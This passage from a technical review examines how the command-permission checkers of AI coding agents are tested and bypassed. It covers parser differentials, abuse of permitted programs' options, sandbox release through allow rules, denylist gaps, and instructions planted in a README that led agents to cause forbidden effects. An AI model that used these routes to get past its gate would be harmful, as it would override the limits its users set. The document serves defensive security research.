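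The team could remove most of these rows by forbidding variables and patterns, but the last row would remain. POSIX defines an eleven-point procedure to decide whether a command name refers to a function, a program or a shell built-in, and the result depends on what the shell has loaded.

Mistakes of this kind have harmed people who were not under attack. Greenberg and Blatt cite a script for Steam, the games platform, that wiped hard drives because its author had misunderstood expansion. Régis-Gianas and Treinen (2018), in the slides *Parsing [S]hell*, describe a milder failure in Debian, a version of Linux. A clean-up script deleted every item of size zero in one folder. Its author had probably assumed that folders never have size zero. The script's text was the same on every machine, but on one user's file system folders could have size zero. The script then tried to delete a folder with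 a command meant for files, and the user couldn't uninstall the package.

State can affect the results of a test suite as well as those of a command. Jing planted 50 faults in his gate, one at a time, and his tests caught 46. After he deleted one decoy file, they caught 47, because one fault involved counting the files a pattern matched. His gate also examines words after expansion, so if a pattern matches exactly one file, the gate can't tell that the command contained a pattern.

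### Aliases and the limits of parsing

An *alias* is a name that the shell replaces with other text before it divides the line into tokens. Jeannerod and colleagues show that an alias can make it impossible to parse a script without running part of it. In Régis-Gianas and Treinen's version of the example, the script runs the program `./foo` and then defines the alias `mystery`. If `./foo` succeeds, the shell will replace `mystery` with `for`, the keyword that begins a loop. If it fails, the shell will replace `mystery` with nothing. A later line that begins with `mystery` is therefore a valid loop if `./foo` succeeded and a syntax error if it failed.

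A parser that handled every such script would have to predict whether an arbitrary program succeeds, which no algorithm can do. Morbig therefore accepts alias definitions only outside conditions and loops. The built-in command `eval` is similarly difficult to parse because it joins its arguments into a new command while the script runs.

Aliases probably matter less for coding agents than this example suggests. By default, Bash ignores them when it runs a script or a command passed to it as text, although other shells may not. Many real scripts are also easier to parse. Morbig parsed 99.9% of the 31,521 POSIX shell scripts that Debian's packages used for installation and removal. That is good evidence that static parsing works on ordinary code, but package maintainers write those scripts to behave predictably, whereas an attacker may choose the strangest syntax available. The figure also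 counts every script for which Morbig produced a syntax tree, without checking that the tree matched how Bash would parse the script. Régis-Gianas and Treinen said in their slides that they did not yet trust Morbig.

They are cautious partly because no simple description of the shell exists to check a parser against. The grammar in the POSIX standard comes with nine special rules that ordinary parser generators can't express. Bash uses a different grammar, plus about 5,000 lines of extra code.

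Analysing scripts without running them is still useful. Felici and colleagues mention ABash, a program that has found bugs in Bash scripts from open-source projects. It may miss bugs or report ones that aren't real, because much of the shell's behaviour depends on what happens when the script runs.

### Dangerous commands inside the grammar

In the examples so far, the checker might misread a text or a state. But if the policy's grammar permits a dangerous command, the checker can allow it without misreading anything.

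The program `sort` prints the lines of a file in order. Suppose the team wants read-only access and adds these rules:

```
Cmd  → sort Args
Args → ARG
Args → ARG Args
```

`ARG` stands for any word. The documentation for `sort` describes an option that writes the sorted lines to a file instead of printing them. A command with this option, an output file name and an input file name has the form `sort ARG ARG ARG`. A command that only reads three files and prints their sorted lines has the same form.

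Every method described above would accept the `sort` command that writes. The command contains no impossible pair, a full parser accepts it, and rule mutation produces only lines outside the grammar. A parser that follows GitHub's specification would return the name `sort` for both commands, and the checker and Bash would agree about where each word begins and ends. A tester who treats the grammar as the written policy will therefore record the approval as correct.

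Li found the same weakness in other inspection programs. Some take arguments that name an output file, and some have options that start another program. Separating options from file names isn't always enough, because at least one common inspection program writes to the second file it is given, even without an option.

The same problem arises when an agent runs a project's tests. Suppose the toy policy contains the rule `Cmd → run-tests`, where `run-tests` starts whatever test files the project contains. The rule produces a single fixed command with no arguments, so the checker has nothing to misread. But if a test file contains an instruction to create `marker.txt`, running the tests creates the file. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues described earlier, attackers' code often ran this way, through the project's normal test command.

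### Would a more detailed grammar solve this?

For `sort`, it largely would. The team can replace the general `ARG` with tokens that have a definite meaning:

```
Cmd  → sort Opts PATH
Opts → (nothing)
Opts → ORDER Opts
```

`ORDER` stands for any option on a short list of options that affect only the order of the printed lines. The output option isn't on the list, so the grammar no longer permits it, and the tester can now add it to the test tokens as `OUTPUT`. Word mutation now inserts it into `sort PATH` to produce `sort OUTPUT PATH`, and correctly labels this command as forbidden because the pair `sort OUTPUT` is impossible. The command is also an active input, because `sort` would treat the path as its output file and overwrite it.

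Li's results suggest that rules for individual programs make a large difference. He built an experimental gate, ShellPlan, and tested it on 55 commands in which permitted programs wrote files or started other programs through their own options and settings. An early prototype without such rules approved 32 of them. The finished version, which lists the acceptable options and arguments for each of 20 common programs, approved none. Li wrote both the commands and the gate, so this result is weaker evidence about options he didn't think to include.

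Such rules must be written carefully because programs differ in how they read their arguments. Several one-letter options may share a single dash, and an option may or may not take the next word as its value. If the grammar treats that word as a value but the program treats it as a file, the checker and the program disagree, much as a checker and a shell can. Li compared his rules with the real programs on whether each of 1,213 options takes the next word as its value. He found nine disagreements in the first round and none in the final round.

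A more detailed description can also follow `cd`. One method is an *attribute grammar*, which attaches values to the symbols of a grammar and computes them as it parses. In the toy policy, the value would be the current folder. Let $d_0$ be the project folder, and let $\mathrm{res}(d, p)$ be the location that path $p$ leads to from folder $d$. For commands joined by `&&`, the folder after command $i$ is

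$$d_i = \begin{cases} \mathrm{res}(d_{i-1}, p) & \text{if command } i \text{ is } \texttt{cd } p, \\ d_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For each path $p$ in command $i$, $\mathrm{res}(d_{i-1}, p)$ must then lie inside the project. This correctly permits `cd notes && cat ../diary.txt` and forbids the same `cat` on its own. When the parser reaches a closing parenthesis, it restores the folder that was current before the opening one. Fischer calls attribute grammars the usual solution for such constraints, but says they destroy the grammar's conceptual simplicity.

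The formula depends on `&&`, which guarantees that any `cd` before the current command has succeeded. After a semicolon, the checker would have to find out whether the folder exists. It also has to read the disk to compute $\mathrm{res}$, because a link inside the project may lead outside the project. The check therefore needs a program that inspects the machine as well as a grammar, and its result may be out of date if a file changes after the check but before the command runs.

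None of this helps with `run-tests`, a fixed command with no options or paths to describe. Li's formal guarantee about what approved commands can do doesn't cover npm, which runs scripts defined by a JavaScript project, or pytest, which runs a Python project's tests. When he applied ShellPlan to recorded agent sessions under a policy that permitted pytest, 44 of the 398 approved commands broke the read-only rules, all of them pytest runs. Pytest routinely saves cache files, so many of these violations may have been harmless, but the command text doesn't show whether they were.

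The checker could read the project's code as well as the command. Jing's gate did this for shell scripts in one of his experiments, because a command that starts a script shows only the script's location. This works well for some files, such as a short test that only adds two numbers. But no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will write a file, for the same reason that no parser can predict whether `./foo` will succeed. Python's grammar determines only whether a test file is well formed, and a well-formed file can still delete the project.

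A person could review the tests once, and the checker could then approve `run-tests` until a file in the project changed. But an agent usually runs the tests because it has just changed a file, so the approval would usually have expired.

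## How can tests reach commands that are dangerous because of what they do?

Testers can also start with an effect that the policy forbids, such as creating a file, and search for a command that has this effect and that the checker approves. This search doesn't use the grammar, so the `sort` command that overwrites a file counts as a wrong approval even though the loose rule `Cmd → sort Args` permits it. For an allowlist, the obvious place to search is the documentation of the programs on it.

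### Tests from manuals

Most Unix programs come with a manual page that lists their options and their operands (the words that aren't options, usually file names). A tester can turn these pages into tests in four steps:

1. List every option and operand of each approved program, along with any environment settings and configuration files that the page mentions.
2. Mark the entries that can write a file, start a program or reach a file outside the project.
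3. For each marked entry, write a command that produces the effect in a harmless form, such as creating `marker.txt`.
4. Run the command in a container to confirm the effect, and record the checker's verdict on the same text.

Suppose the toy policy allows `sort` for reading files inside the project folder, and the checker approves it with any arguments. Part of the list for the GNU version would look like this:

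| Entry in the manual | Mark | Contained test |
|---|---|---|
| options that change the order of the lines | none | sort `a.txt` in reverse (the checker should approve) |
| option that names an output file | writes a file | name `marker.txt` as the output |
| option that names a program for compressing temporary files | starts a program | name a harmless script that creates `marker.txt` |
| option that takes the names of the input files from another file | reads elsewhere | supply a list that contains `../diary.txt` |

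The third test is easy to get wrong because `sort` uses temporary files only when its input is too large to sort in memory. With a three-line file, it never starts the compression program, so the test is inert. Step 4 catches this if the tester runs the command before drawing conclusions from the checker's verdict.

Li drew the 55 program-behaviour tests from manual pages. One test per entry is enough to expose a checker that ignores options. A checker that filters options needs more tests, because it may recognise one spelling of an option and miss another. The same option may have a one-letter form, a long name and, in many GNU programs, any unambiguous shortening of the long name.

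The method also works for the toy command `run-tests`, even though its manual might list no dangerous options. The contained test uses the earlier example of a test file that creates `marker.txt`. Any checker that approves `run-tests` unconditionally will fail, so the result is more informative about the team's policy than about the checker.

### Can a language model read the manuals?

Compiling these lists by hand is slow, so several research groups have used a language model instead. *The Command Line GUIde* (Kasibatla, Medleri Hiremath and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for giving command-line programs a graphical interface, with a button or text box for each option. The system uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write a grammar of a program's options from its manual page.

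The model first writes 10 valid test invocations of the program, then 10 more that vary the number of arguments and how they are written. Next, it drafts the grammar. A test passes only if the grammar accepts the invocation and identifies every option in it, so a rule that treats several options as one argument fails. The model then repairs the grammar in three stages, fixing syntax errors in the grammar, then rules in the wrong order, then failing tests. If the grammar still fails any of the 20 tests, the process starts again, up to five times, though most programs needed no restart.

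Kasibatla and colleagues tried the grammars on 8,653 commands that other researchers had collected from the web, covering 20 common programs. On average, a grammar accepted 89.8% of the commands for its program. Fourteen grammars accepted more than 90%, and these were the other six:

| Program | Commands accepted | Main reason for the failures |
|---|---|---|
| `split` | 85.9% | mistakes in two options |
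| `find` | 81.7% | a nested query language of its own |
| `rsync` | 80.8% | an exceptionally long manual page |
| `uniq` | 77.4% | shorthands missing from the manual |
| `tail` | 64.6% | a shorthand missing from the manual |
| `head` | 52.9% | the same shorthand |

`head` and `tail` accept a dash followed by a number of lines as shorthand. Once the researchers added this shorthand by hand, both grammars accepted about 97%. The shorthand is harmless, but it shows that a program can accept arguments that its manual page omits, and a test suite built only from manuals would not cover them.

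This usability study provides little evidence about dangerous options. All 20 test invocations are valid, so none checks whether the grammar rejects anything. The commands from the web are ones people commonly type, and a grammar could accept nearly all of them while lacking a rare option that writes a file. The average also obscures the approach's poor results on `find`, which accounts for 60% of the commands. In a sample of ten, the researchers couldn't rebuild any `find` command with the buttons, because the interface offered more than 1,000 forms of it.

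*Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) goes further and runs the commands. It uses a language model, GPT-4o, only to turn a program's documentation into a structured description of its options and operands. Ordinary code then combines the options and pairs each combination with different arrangements of files, for instance with the named file present, absent or replaced by a folder. It runs every case in a sandbox and records what happens to the files.

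The model's descriptions matched a hand-checked version for 116 of 120 programs. The hand-checked version took two graduate students 80 person-hours. In one of the four mismatches, the model left out three options for `sort`, including the one that names a compression program, which is the kind of option a security tester needs to find. An accuracy figure that weights every option equally can therefore be misleadingly high.

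Running the combinations takes time. For `rm`, the program that deletes files, Lamprou and colleagues generated 8,749,056 combinations of arguments and file arrangements. Testing up to four options per command would have taken more than a day for 24 of the 120 programs, but with a limit of two options, 103 programs finished within an hour. The researchers justify the lower limit with a survey of shell scripts on GitHub, in which more than 99% of invocations had at most two options. Testing options singly and in pairs is a sensible place to start, since one option is often enough to write a file, but an attacker has no reason to stay within ordinary usage.

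*Caruca* treats programs as correct and describes their normal behaviour, so a security tester would have to extend it. It records file activity but doesn't check for newly started programs by default. It doesn't vary environment settings or create links. It also fills text arguments with sample values, so an argument that should name a compression program could get a random word, which won't start any program.

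Some programs have no documentation that a tool can use. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a paper on checking agents' commands before they run, introduces a verifier that extracts option lists from help messages and manual pages, and reports that it found at least one option for 91.1% of the programs. The verifier skips the option check for the rest. That is reasonable for a tool that catches typing errors, but a command gate should escalate when it can't find a program's options.

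### ShellSieve

Chen and Lin searched a whole machine for ways to produce a given effect. Their tool, ShellSieve, looks for gaps in denylists. One denylist they found on GitHub has six rules, which stop `cat`, `head`, `tail`, `less`, `more` and `grep` from opening files with `.env` in their names. Whoever wrote the list presumably wanted to keep passwords out of the agent's context. But a program for comparing two files can also print one, and so can a program for copying files if the destination is the terminal, and the list blocks neither.

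To say that these programs do the same thing, the researchers define an *operation* as a change in the state of the system. If $S$ is the set of possible states of, say, the file system, an operation is a function

$$o : S \to S,$$

and a command performs $o$ if it turns the state $s$ into $o(s)$. How the command gets there doesn't matter. Taken literally, the definition is too strict, because a command that printed a file and also wrote a log entry would be performing some other operation. In practice, ShellSieve's checks look only for the change that matters and ignore the rest.

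The study covers seven file operations: reading (which here includes printing the content), writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions, and changing the owner or group. Moving a file counts as a copy followed by a deletion. Starting a program is excluded because it leaves no single, consistent trace on the file system.

Denylists rarely come with a stated purpose, so Chen and Lin infer it. They assume that a list is meant to stop an operation if it blocks at least one command that performs it. The list *fully blocks* the operation if it blocks every such command on the machine, and otherwise blocks it *incompletely*. (The printed formula for full blocking has a stray negation sign, which would make it impossible to satisfy, but the accompanying text is clear.) Any unblocked command that performs the operation is a *bypass*.

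The search has four stages:

1. **Propose.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives a program's help message and manual page, plus any entry in GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ordinary programs that attackers misuse. It suggests arguments that would make the program perform one of the seven operations without help from any other command. It uses placeholders for file names, so that one suggestion covers many files.
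2. **Validate.** ShellSieve replaces the placeholders with freshly made files, runs the command in a sandbox and checks for the effect, using the canary tokens described earlier.
3. **Repair.** If the check fails, the model gets the output, the exit code and any error message, and may revise the suggestion up to five times. It can also give up. It doesn't see the GTFOBins entry at this stage, because the researchers consider that source more likely to be wrong or out of date.
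4. **Match.** ShellSieve compares the operations that each program performs with those that each denylist blocks.

Validation matters because the model can propose operations that a command doesn't perform. For example, when the copying program is used to copy a file to the terminal, the model might propose both copying and reading. The check for copying fails because no second file appears where the model predicted, while the check for reading passes because the token appears in the output. ShellSieve therefore records only reading.

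The same steps, starting from the commands in a denylist's rules, show what the denylist blocks. The researchers applied these steps to every program in a standard Debian Linux image, which took three hours and cost $25 in model fees.

### What the denylists missed

The 1,709 lists came from public GitHub repositories and contained 13,332 rules in total. Claude Code accounted for 1,000 of the lists (a random sample of 24,453), Codex for 136 and OpenCode for 573. The paper gives the total number of lists as 1,731 in one place, but its breakdowns by agent and by popularity both add up to 1,709.

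For each of seven operations, Chen and Lin took the denylists that blocked at least one command performing it and calculated the share that were fragile, meaning that they left another such command open. The shares ranged from 69.0% to 98.6%. A list can be complete for one operation and incomplete for another, so neither figure is the proportion of all lists that are fragile.

They also counted the additional commands that a list would have to block to close the gap:

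| Operation | Fewest | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| read | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| write | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| create | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| delete | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| copy | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| change permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| change owner or group | 7 | 11 | 12 |

The average of 217 that the paper highlights is for reading alone. Completing a list for all the operations it blocks would take 180 more commands on average and 603 at most. This average is lower than 217 because many lists don't try to block reading.

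It is also unclear what "command" means in these counts. Elsewhere, the paper compares commands that perform one operation with commands that perform several, 144 in all. Unless that comparison left many out, the 217 commands can't all be different programs, and the same program may be counted once for each form of its arguments.

The true gaps could be larger, since the model finds only some of the bypasses on a machine. But the way the study infers a list's purpose tends to overstate them. The researchers acknowledge that they count a list meant to stop code execution as an attempt to block several file operations. A developer who denies one language interpreter may never have intended to stop every program that can create a file, yet the study classifies the list as fragile if any such program remains. The inference is much safer for lists like the one protecting `.env` files.

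The evidence on what causes bypasses is mixed. For every operation except deletion, less widely installed programs were more likely to be bypasses, which fits the idea that list authors overlook programs they don't know. Programs that perform several operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for programs that perform only one. The researchers conclude that list authors deliberately leave out versatile programs because those programs are useful. That may be true, but a program that performs several operations also has more chances to get past a list, whatever the list's author intended.

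They reject a third explanation, that a program's apparent purpose hides its ability to cause harm. They used tldr pages, which are short community-written summaries of what programs are commonly used for. Among programs whose summary mentions reading a file, 45.0% were bypasses for reading, compared with 15.3% of the rest. A difference is expected, since a program described as reading files usually can. These percentages aren't enough to tell whether most bypasses are hidden, because that also depends on how many programs are in each group. The 15.3% is more useful to a tester, because it means a short summary isn't a safe basis for deciding which programs are harmless.

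### From denylists to allowlists

An allowlist often contains a denylist. Suppose the toy team fixes its rule for `sort` by approving every option except the one that names an output file. The rule is then a denylist with one entry, and it still permits the option that starts a compression program. Li found that one agent's hand-written restrictions on 15 programs still let through 20 of the 55 program-behaviour tests.

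Claude Code's auto mode had a gap of the same kind. To ignore the broad allow rules described earlier, this mode needs a list of the programs they might name. Chen and Lin found by experiment that 19 commands were on the list, including interpreters, shells and package managers' commands for running scripts. The list omitted a text-processing program that is on practically every Unix system and can also start a shell, so an allow rule for that program would have stayed in force. Chen and Lin reported this to Anthropic, which was still reviewing it when they wrote.

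The comparison is limited, though, because an allowlist doesn't approve programs that aren't on it. If the toy list contains only `ls`, `cat`, `wc` and `sort`, the hundreds of other commands that can read or write a file all go to the user for approval. Ignorance of obscure programs, the best supported of the three explanations, therefore does no harm here. The 69.0–98.6% range doesn't show how many allowlists are unsafe, and ShellSieve didn't test any.

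The danger from versatile programs carries over, since they are the ones developers are most likely to want on an allowlist. The danger from not knowing a program's obscure options carries over too. And if one approved program can start any other, as an interpreter can, the allowlist loses its main advantage.

A tester could adapt ShellSieve to an allowlist by giving the model only the manuals of approved programs and counting a suggestion only if the checker approved it and the sandbox confirmed a forbidden effect. The checker's refusals could go back to the model along with the other error messages. With four programs to search instead of a whole Debian system, the tester could make many more attempts per option. The sandbox would also need to trace newly started programs. As with denylists, a search may find nothing just because the model didn't suggest the right arguments.

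An agent may also be able to produce the same effect without the shell. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project, and examines which of them Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI could bring about by any route, and with whose participation. OpenCode's planning mode restricts its file-editing tool, but the agent could reach the same 537 outcomes as in normal mode because it still had the shell. Gemini CLI's planning mode removes the shell, and there the number fell from 552 to 76. Conversely, an agent whose shell rules forbid writing files may still be able to write them through its editing tool, and a search limited to shell commands would not find this.

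## What did tests of real coding agents find?

In November 2026, Li used ParseGap to test the checkers of eight coding agents: Roo Code, Cline, Continue, OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Mistral Vibe and Codex. All eight approved commands whose effects the written policy forbade. Li counted an approval as wrong only if the same command produced a forbidden effect when run in Bash.

### Six suites and three sets of rules

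The test commands came from six suites. The last column leaves out commands that turned out to be inert.

| Suite | Where the commands came from | Active cases |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory replays | demonstrations in published advisories | 33 of 34 |
| Grammar combinations | shell constructs combined systematically | 405 of 420 |
| Attack templates | patterns written to look like attacks | 968 of 1,007 |
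| Mutated commands | random changes to commands | 2,685 of 3,000 |
| Program behaviour | manual pages of permitted programs | 55 of 57 |
| Project files | 8 attempts to alter Git's own data and 20 to alter ordinary files | 28 of 28 |

That makes 4,174 active cases. Li counted each suite separately, so a command that appears in two suites counts twice. The suite of mutated commands makes up 64% of the total, and the suite of program-behaviour commands makes up 1.3%.

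He configured the checkers with three sets of rules, which he calls profiles, and translated each one into every product's own format as closely as that format allowed:

- The **read-only profile** is the policy for inspecting files described earlier. It has no deny rules.
- The **developer profile** has a shorter allowlist of 11 entries, one of which runs a JavaScript project's tests. It also denies five programs, including those for deleting files, downloading and gaining administrator rights.
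- The **denylist profile** combines a broad allowlist with ten denied programs. In OpenCode, the allowlist covers every command.

Compared with the read-only profile, approval rates mostly fell under the developer profile and rose under the denylist profile. Codex approved 3.6% of the mutated commands under the read-only profile, 1.9% under the developer profile and 7.7% under the denylist profile. Qwen Code approved 30.4%, 20.0% and 75.9%, respectively. Only the read-only figures are actual false-allow rates, because the read-only rules decided which commands were active.

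Cline and Continue each approved the same share of the mutated commands under all three profiles, probably because their checkers rely on built-in judgments. Cline's planning mode has a fixed read-only guard, and Continue has its own security classifier.

### Good at syntax, bad at program behaviour

The next table gives false-allow rates under the read-only profile, in order of the first column.

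| Checker | Grammar combinations (405) | Mutated commands (2,685) | Program behaviour (55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Vibe | 1.5% | 3.9% | 36.4% |
| Codex | 3.0% | 3.6% | 70.9% |
| Continue | 3.7% | 3.9% | 16.4% |
| OpenCode | 3.7% | 10.3% | 74.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 4.0% | 6.9% | 74.5% |
| Cline | 44.0% | 48.7% | 80.0% |
| Qwen Code | 54.6% | 30.4% | 85.5% |
| Roo Code | 55.8% | 28.0% | 74.5% |

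Codex wrongly approved 12 of the 405 grammar combinations but 39 of the 55 program-behaviour commands. It approved few of the grammar combinations because it doesn't split lines with more complex syntax, so an allow rule for one program won't match them. This precaution doesn't stop a `sort` command that overwrites a file, because such a command can consist entirely of plain words.

An agent's approval rate on the grammar combinations was a poor predictor of how many program-behaviour commands it approved. OpenCode and Roo Code each approved 41 of the program-behaviour commands, although Roo Code's rate on the grammar combinations was 15 times OpenCode's. Continue had the same rate as OpenCode on the grammar combinations but approved only 9 of the program-behaviour commands.

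If Li had pooled all 4,174 cases into one score, it would have hidden the problem. Codex's false-allow rate would have been about 4.5%, because the suite on which it did worst contains so few commands. A developer who saw only that number might reasonably conclude that the checker was nearly sound.

The results for Continue partly agree with Adversa AI's survey of 11 open-source agents. According to SC Media, Continue was the only agent in that survey to block every bypass tried, which it did by evaluating commands with several components. ParseGap also puts Continue ahead on program behaviour but found false allows in all six suites, which may just be because it tried more commands. Continue's low false-allow rate is also partly due to its asking for approval of many harmless commands.

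### Did the checkers only follow their rules?

Li's written policy is about effects, so he counts approving a `sort` command that writes a file as a false allow, even if the user's rule allows `sort`. A vendor could object that this looks like an error in the rule, and that the last column therefore measures the rules as much as the checkers.

Users can't easily write a better rule, which weakens the objection. In OpenAI's format for Codex, a pattern specifies the first words of a command and leaves the rest open, so allowing `sort` allows it with any option. The user can add a rule that forbids the output option, but that rule applies only when the option is in the position the pattern gives. No set of such patterns can fully express "sort files, but never write one", so the rule format is at least partly responsible.

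Mistral Vibe, which has hand-written restrictions on 15 programs, also checks whether paths lie outside the project. It approved about half as many program-behaviour commands as Codex. Those it approved include some whose dangerous part is in an argument written in a program's own small language, which a check for suspicious paths doesn't cover.

### Errors in parsing

Li sorts wrong approvals into three kinds, based on where the gate's assessment of a command differs from what happens. In a parsing failure, the checker approves a command because it parses it differently from Bash (a parser differential). In a program-behaviour failure, the checker and Bash agree on the commands and their words, but a program's arguments, environment settings or redirections cause harm. In a sandbox failure, approving the command removes a restriction that would have prevented the harm. One command can fail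 in more than one of these ways.

The most far-reaching parsing fault is in tree-sitter-bash, an open-source parser that several agents use. On certain inputs, it misses the boundary between two commands and treats the second as an argument of the first. Li confirmed the fault in Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI. If the first command is harmless and on the allowlist, the checker approves the line and Bash runs both commands. Deny rules don't stop the second command because the checker doesn't recognize it as a command. Mistral Vibe's 15 program restrictions and its path check fail for the same reason.

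Mistral Vibe had the lowest false-allow rate of the eight agents on the grammar combinations, at 1.5%, but this fault still let a forbidden command past all its defences. An attacker who knows the rules needs only one construction that gets through, and can use it every time.

A fault in a shared parser affects every product that depends on the affected behaviour, but one correction could help all of them if each vendor installs it. The other parsing faults that the preprint attributes to particular products are in the code of Roo Code, Cline, Continue or Gemini CLI, and each fault needs its own fix.

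### Errors about what programs do

The program-behaviour failures came from the output-file arguments and program-starting options described earlier, and from environment settings at the start of a line. In 18 of the 55 cases, the forbidden effect was starting another program. Mistral Vibe approved 7 of these, and six other checkers approved between 8 and 16. The log for Continue doesn't list these 18 cases separately.

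Starting another program is the more serious outcome, because the second program may be one the user has explicitly denied. In live runs with Codex and Roo Code, a permitted text-processing program started a shell, which then ran `touch`. Codex had a rule forbidding `touch`, and Roo Code was supposed to ask before running it. Neither checker applied its rule, because neither had identified `touch` as a command in the line.

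Roo Code, OpenCode, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code also failed to guard against redirections that write a file. This is a simpler omission, since a redirection is visible in the command's text and can be detected without knowing any program's options.

### When approval removes the sandbox

Codex can run commands in a sandbox. On Linux, Li ran three of the suites in the sandbox's read-only mode and found no lasting change to any file he monitored. He then considered the same mode with allow rules for the inspection programs. Codex runs a line without the sandbox when every command in it matches an allow rule.

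| Suite | Cases that changed files inside the read-only sandbox | Cases that the allow rules release from the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory replays (33) | 0 | 7 |
| Program behaviour (55) | 0 | 39 |
| Project files (28) | 0 | 15 |

The two columns measure slightly different things. Inside the sandbox, Li counted only changes to files, so his count would miss a forbidden program that ran without changing any. He derived the second column from the checker's verdicts and confirmed in ten live runs that Codex had started no sandbox. Those runs tested five commands with each of two models, so they confirm the mechanism but don't cover every case in the table.

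He classifies this as a defect, but OpenAI's page on rules already documented the behaviour in May 2026. Another page of OpenAI's documentation recommends rules for workflows that need a specific exception. On that reading, Codex works as documented, and the dispute is about whether the design is wise.

There is a good case that allowing a command shouldn't always let it run outside the sandbox. A developer who chooses read-only mode and also allows `sort` has made two requests that don't obviously conflict. Codex could satisfy both by running `sort` inside the sandbox without a prompt. If a command needs network access or must write outside the project, leaving the sandbox may be the reason for the rule. Codex uses one setting for both situations.

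Codex also had a problem with its danger classifier, the built-in check for commands that no rule covers. In the mode that lets the agent write inside the project, the classifier rated 954 of the 968 attack templates safe to run without asking. This time the sandbox stayed on, which limited the damage. It blocked every lasting change outside the project and protected all 8 targets in Git's own data, but allowed all 20 attempts to alter ordinary project files, as that mode is meant to do. An agent could still delete or overwrite the developer's source code without a prompt, because the classifier recognised only some kinds of deletion.

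Li found another problem in Codex that no command gate could have caught. Codex itself ran a Git command to check the project's status before the model had proposed anything. In an untrusted project, the repository's settings could make that command start another program outside the sandbox, even in read-only mode.

### Seventeen root causes

Many wrong approvals shared a cause, so Li merged the variants that passed through the same decision in the code, leaving 17 root causes.

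| Type | Number | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 7 | the checker and Bash find different commands or words |
| Rule precedence | 1 | an allow rule overrides a stricter verdict |
| Program behaviour | 5 | arguments, environment settings or redirections cause the effect |
| Sandbox or danger classifier | 2 | approval removes the sandbox, or the classifier misses a danger |
| Permissive defaults | 2 | a mode for running without a user approves commands automatically |

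He counts the first 15 as defects. The last two are choices that the vendors made about how their products run unattended.

The precedence fault is in Qwen Code. A built-in check correctly returns "ask" for a class of risky commands, but a later step lets a matching allow rule change that result to "allow". Only a "deny" result can't be overridden. The check does detect the danger, so parsing isn't the cause. According to Li, this fault accounts for Qwen Code's false-allow rates of 63.6% on the advisory replays and 43.3% on the attack templates. Correcting it could greatly lower those rates without fixing the program-behaviour problem.

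The number of root causes of each type doesn't show how much harm that type can do. Parsing has seven root causes and program behaviour has five, but most of the parsing faults are in a single product, while every checker has program-behaviour failures. The 17 root causes may also need more than 17 repairs, because several vendors may each have to restrict the same option of the same program.

### Trials with real models

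If a checker tested in isolation wrongly approves a command, another part of the agent might still stop it. Li first tested for this in Roo Code, Cline, Continue and OpenCode by replacing the language model with fixed responses. All 28 runs produced the expected file change. He then ran the command-line versions of all eight agents with two real models, gpt-5.6-luna and deepseek-v4.1-flash.

Each of the two models went through 28 control trials. In 10, the agent had to run a harmless command, and in the other 18, a deny rule or the sandbox had to stop a forbidden one. All 56 trials came out as expected. The gates were therefore on and blocked forbidden commands that the agent proposed plainly, so a successful attack can't be explained by a gate that was switched off.

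For the main trials, Li separated agents with restrictive rules from agents in a mode that permits the effect by default. The table shows how often the forbidden effect occurred in each model's 33 trials with configured rules.

| Agent | gpt-5.6-luna | deepseek-v4.1-flash |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini CLI | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Roo Code | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Qwen Code | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
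| Mistral Vibe | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| OpenCode | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Cline | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| **Total** | **32 of 33** | **24 of 33** |

The gap between the models has little to do with the gates. In six of the nine trials that failed with deepseek-v4.1-flash, the model never issued a shell command. In two more, it rewrote the command in a form that made Mistral Vibe ask for approval. In the last, Qwen Code blocked the command by applying a rule about editing files to a program that writes a file. The same block caused the only failure with gpt-5.6-luna.

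The other 13 trials per model used permissive modes. The effect occurred in all 13 with gpt-5.6-luna and in 10 with deepseek-v4.1-flash. Continue was tested only in this group. Its checker did best on program behaviour, but when Continue runs without a user, its default setting allows shell commands unless a rule denies them. The preprint's headline finding, that effects occurred in all 16 combinations of agent and model, therefore combines 14 cases where restrictive rules failed with two, both using Continue, where the default was permissive.

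### How often would this happen in use?

The 97% success rate with gpt-5.6-luna doesn't mean that 97% of attacks on these agents would work. The prompts asked the model directly to run the test command, and Li designed the trials to show that the effects were possible. An attack through planted text has to get past more stages:

$$\Pr(\text{harm}) = \Pr(R)\,\Pr(C \mid R)\,\Pr(A \mid R, C)$$

Here $R$ means that the agent reads the planted text, $C$ that the model then proposes a command that would cause harm, and $A$ that the gate approves it. The direct trials skip $R$ because the request comes from the user. This makes $C$ much more likely, because a user's request is less suspect than text in a stranger's file. The trials also use commands chosen to exploit known faults, which makes $A$ nearly certain. They do show that these products will usually run such a command once the model issues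 it.

In a smaller set of trials, Li planted the instructions in a project's README for the agent to read. With gpt-5.6-luna, the effect occurred in all 4 trials with OpenCode and all 5 with Roo Code. With deepseek-v4.1-flash, it occurred in 2 of 4 and 1 of 5. This setup is closer to a real attack, but 18 trials on two agents are too few to give a reliable rate, and one researcher wrote all the instructions. The much larger experiment by Zhu and colleagues is a better basis for estimating how often planted code fools a model.

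Li's replay of recorded sessions gives some idea of what checkers approve when nobody is attacking. He took 1,457 shell commands from 60 sessions in which agents worked on real software projects, and tested ShellPlan and six of the vendors' checkers on them under the read-only profile. For each checker, he then counted the approved commands that broke the read-only rules, excluding Git's routine updates to its own index.

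| Checker | Commands approved | Approved commands that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 185 | 0 (0%) |
| Codex | 342 | 4 (1.2%) |
| Gemini CLI | 350 | 4 (1.1%) |
| Roo Code | 353 | 4 (1.1%) |
| OpenCode | 542 | 64 (11.8%) |
| Cline | 1,198 | 624 (52.1%) |

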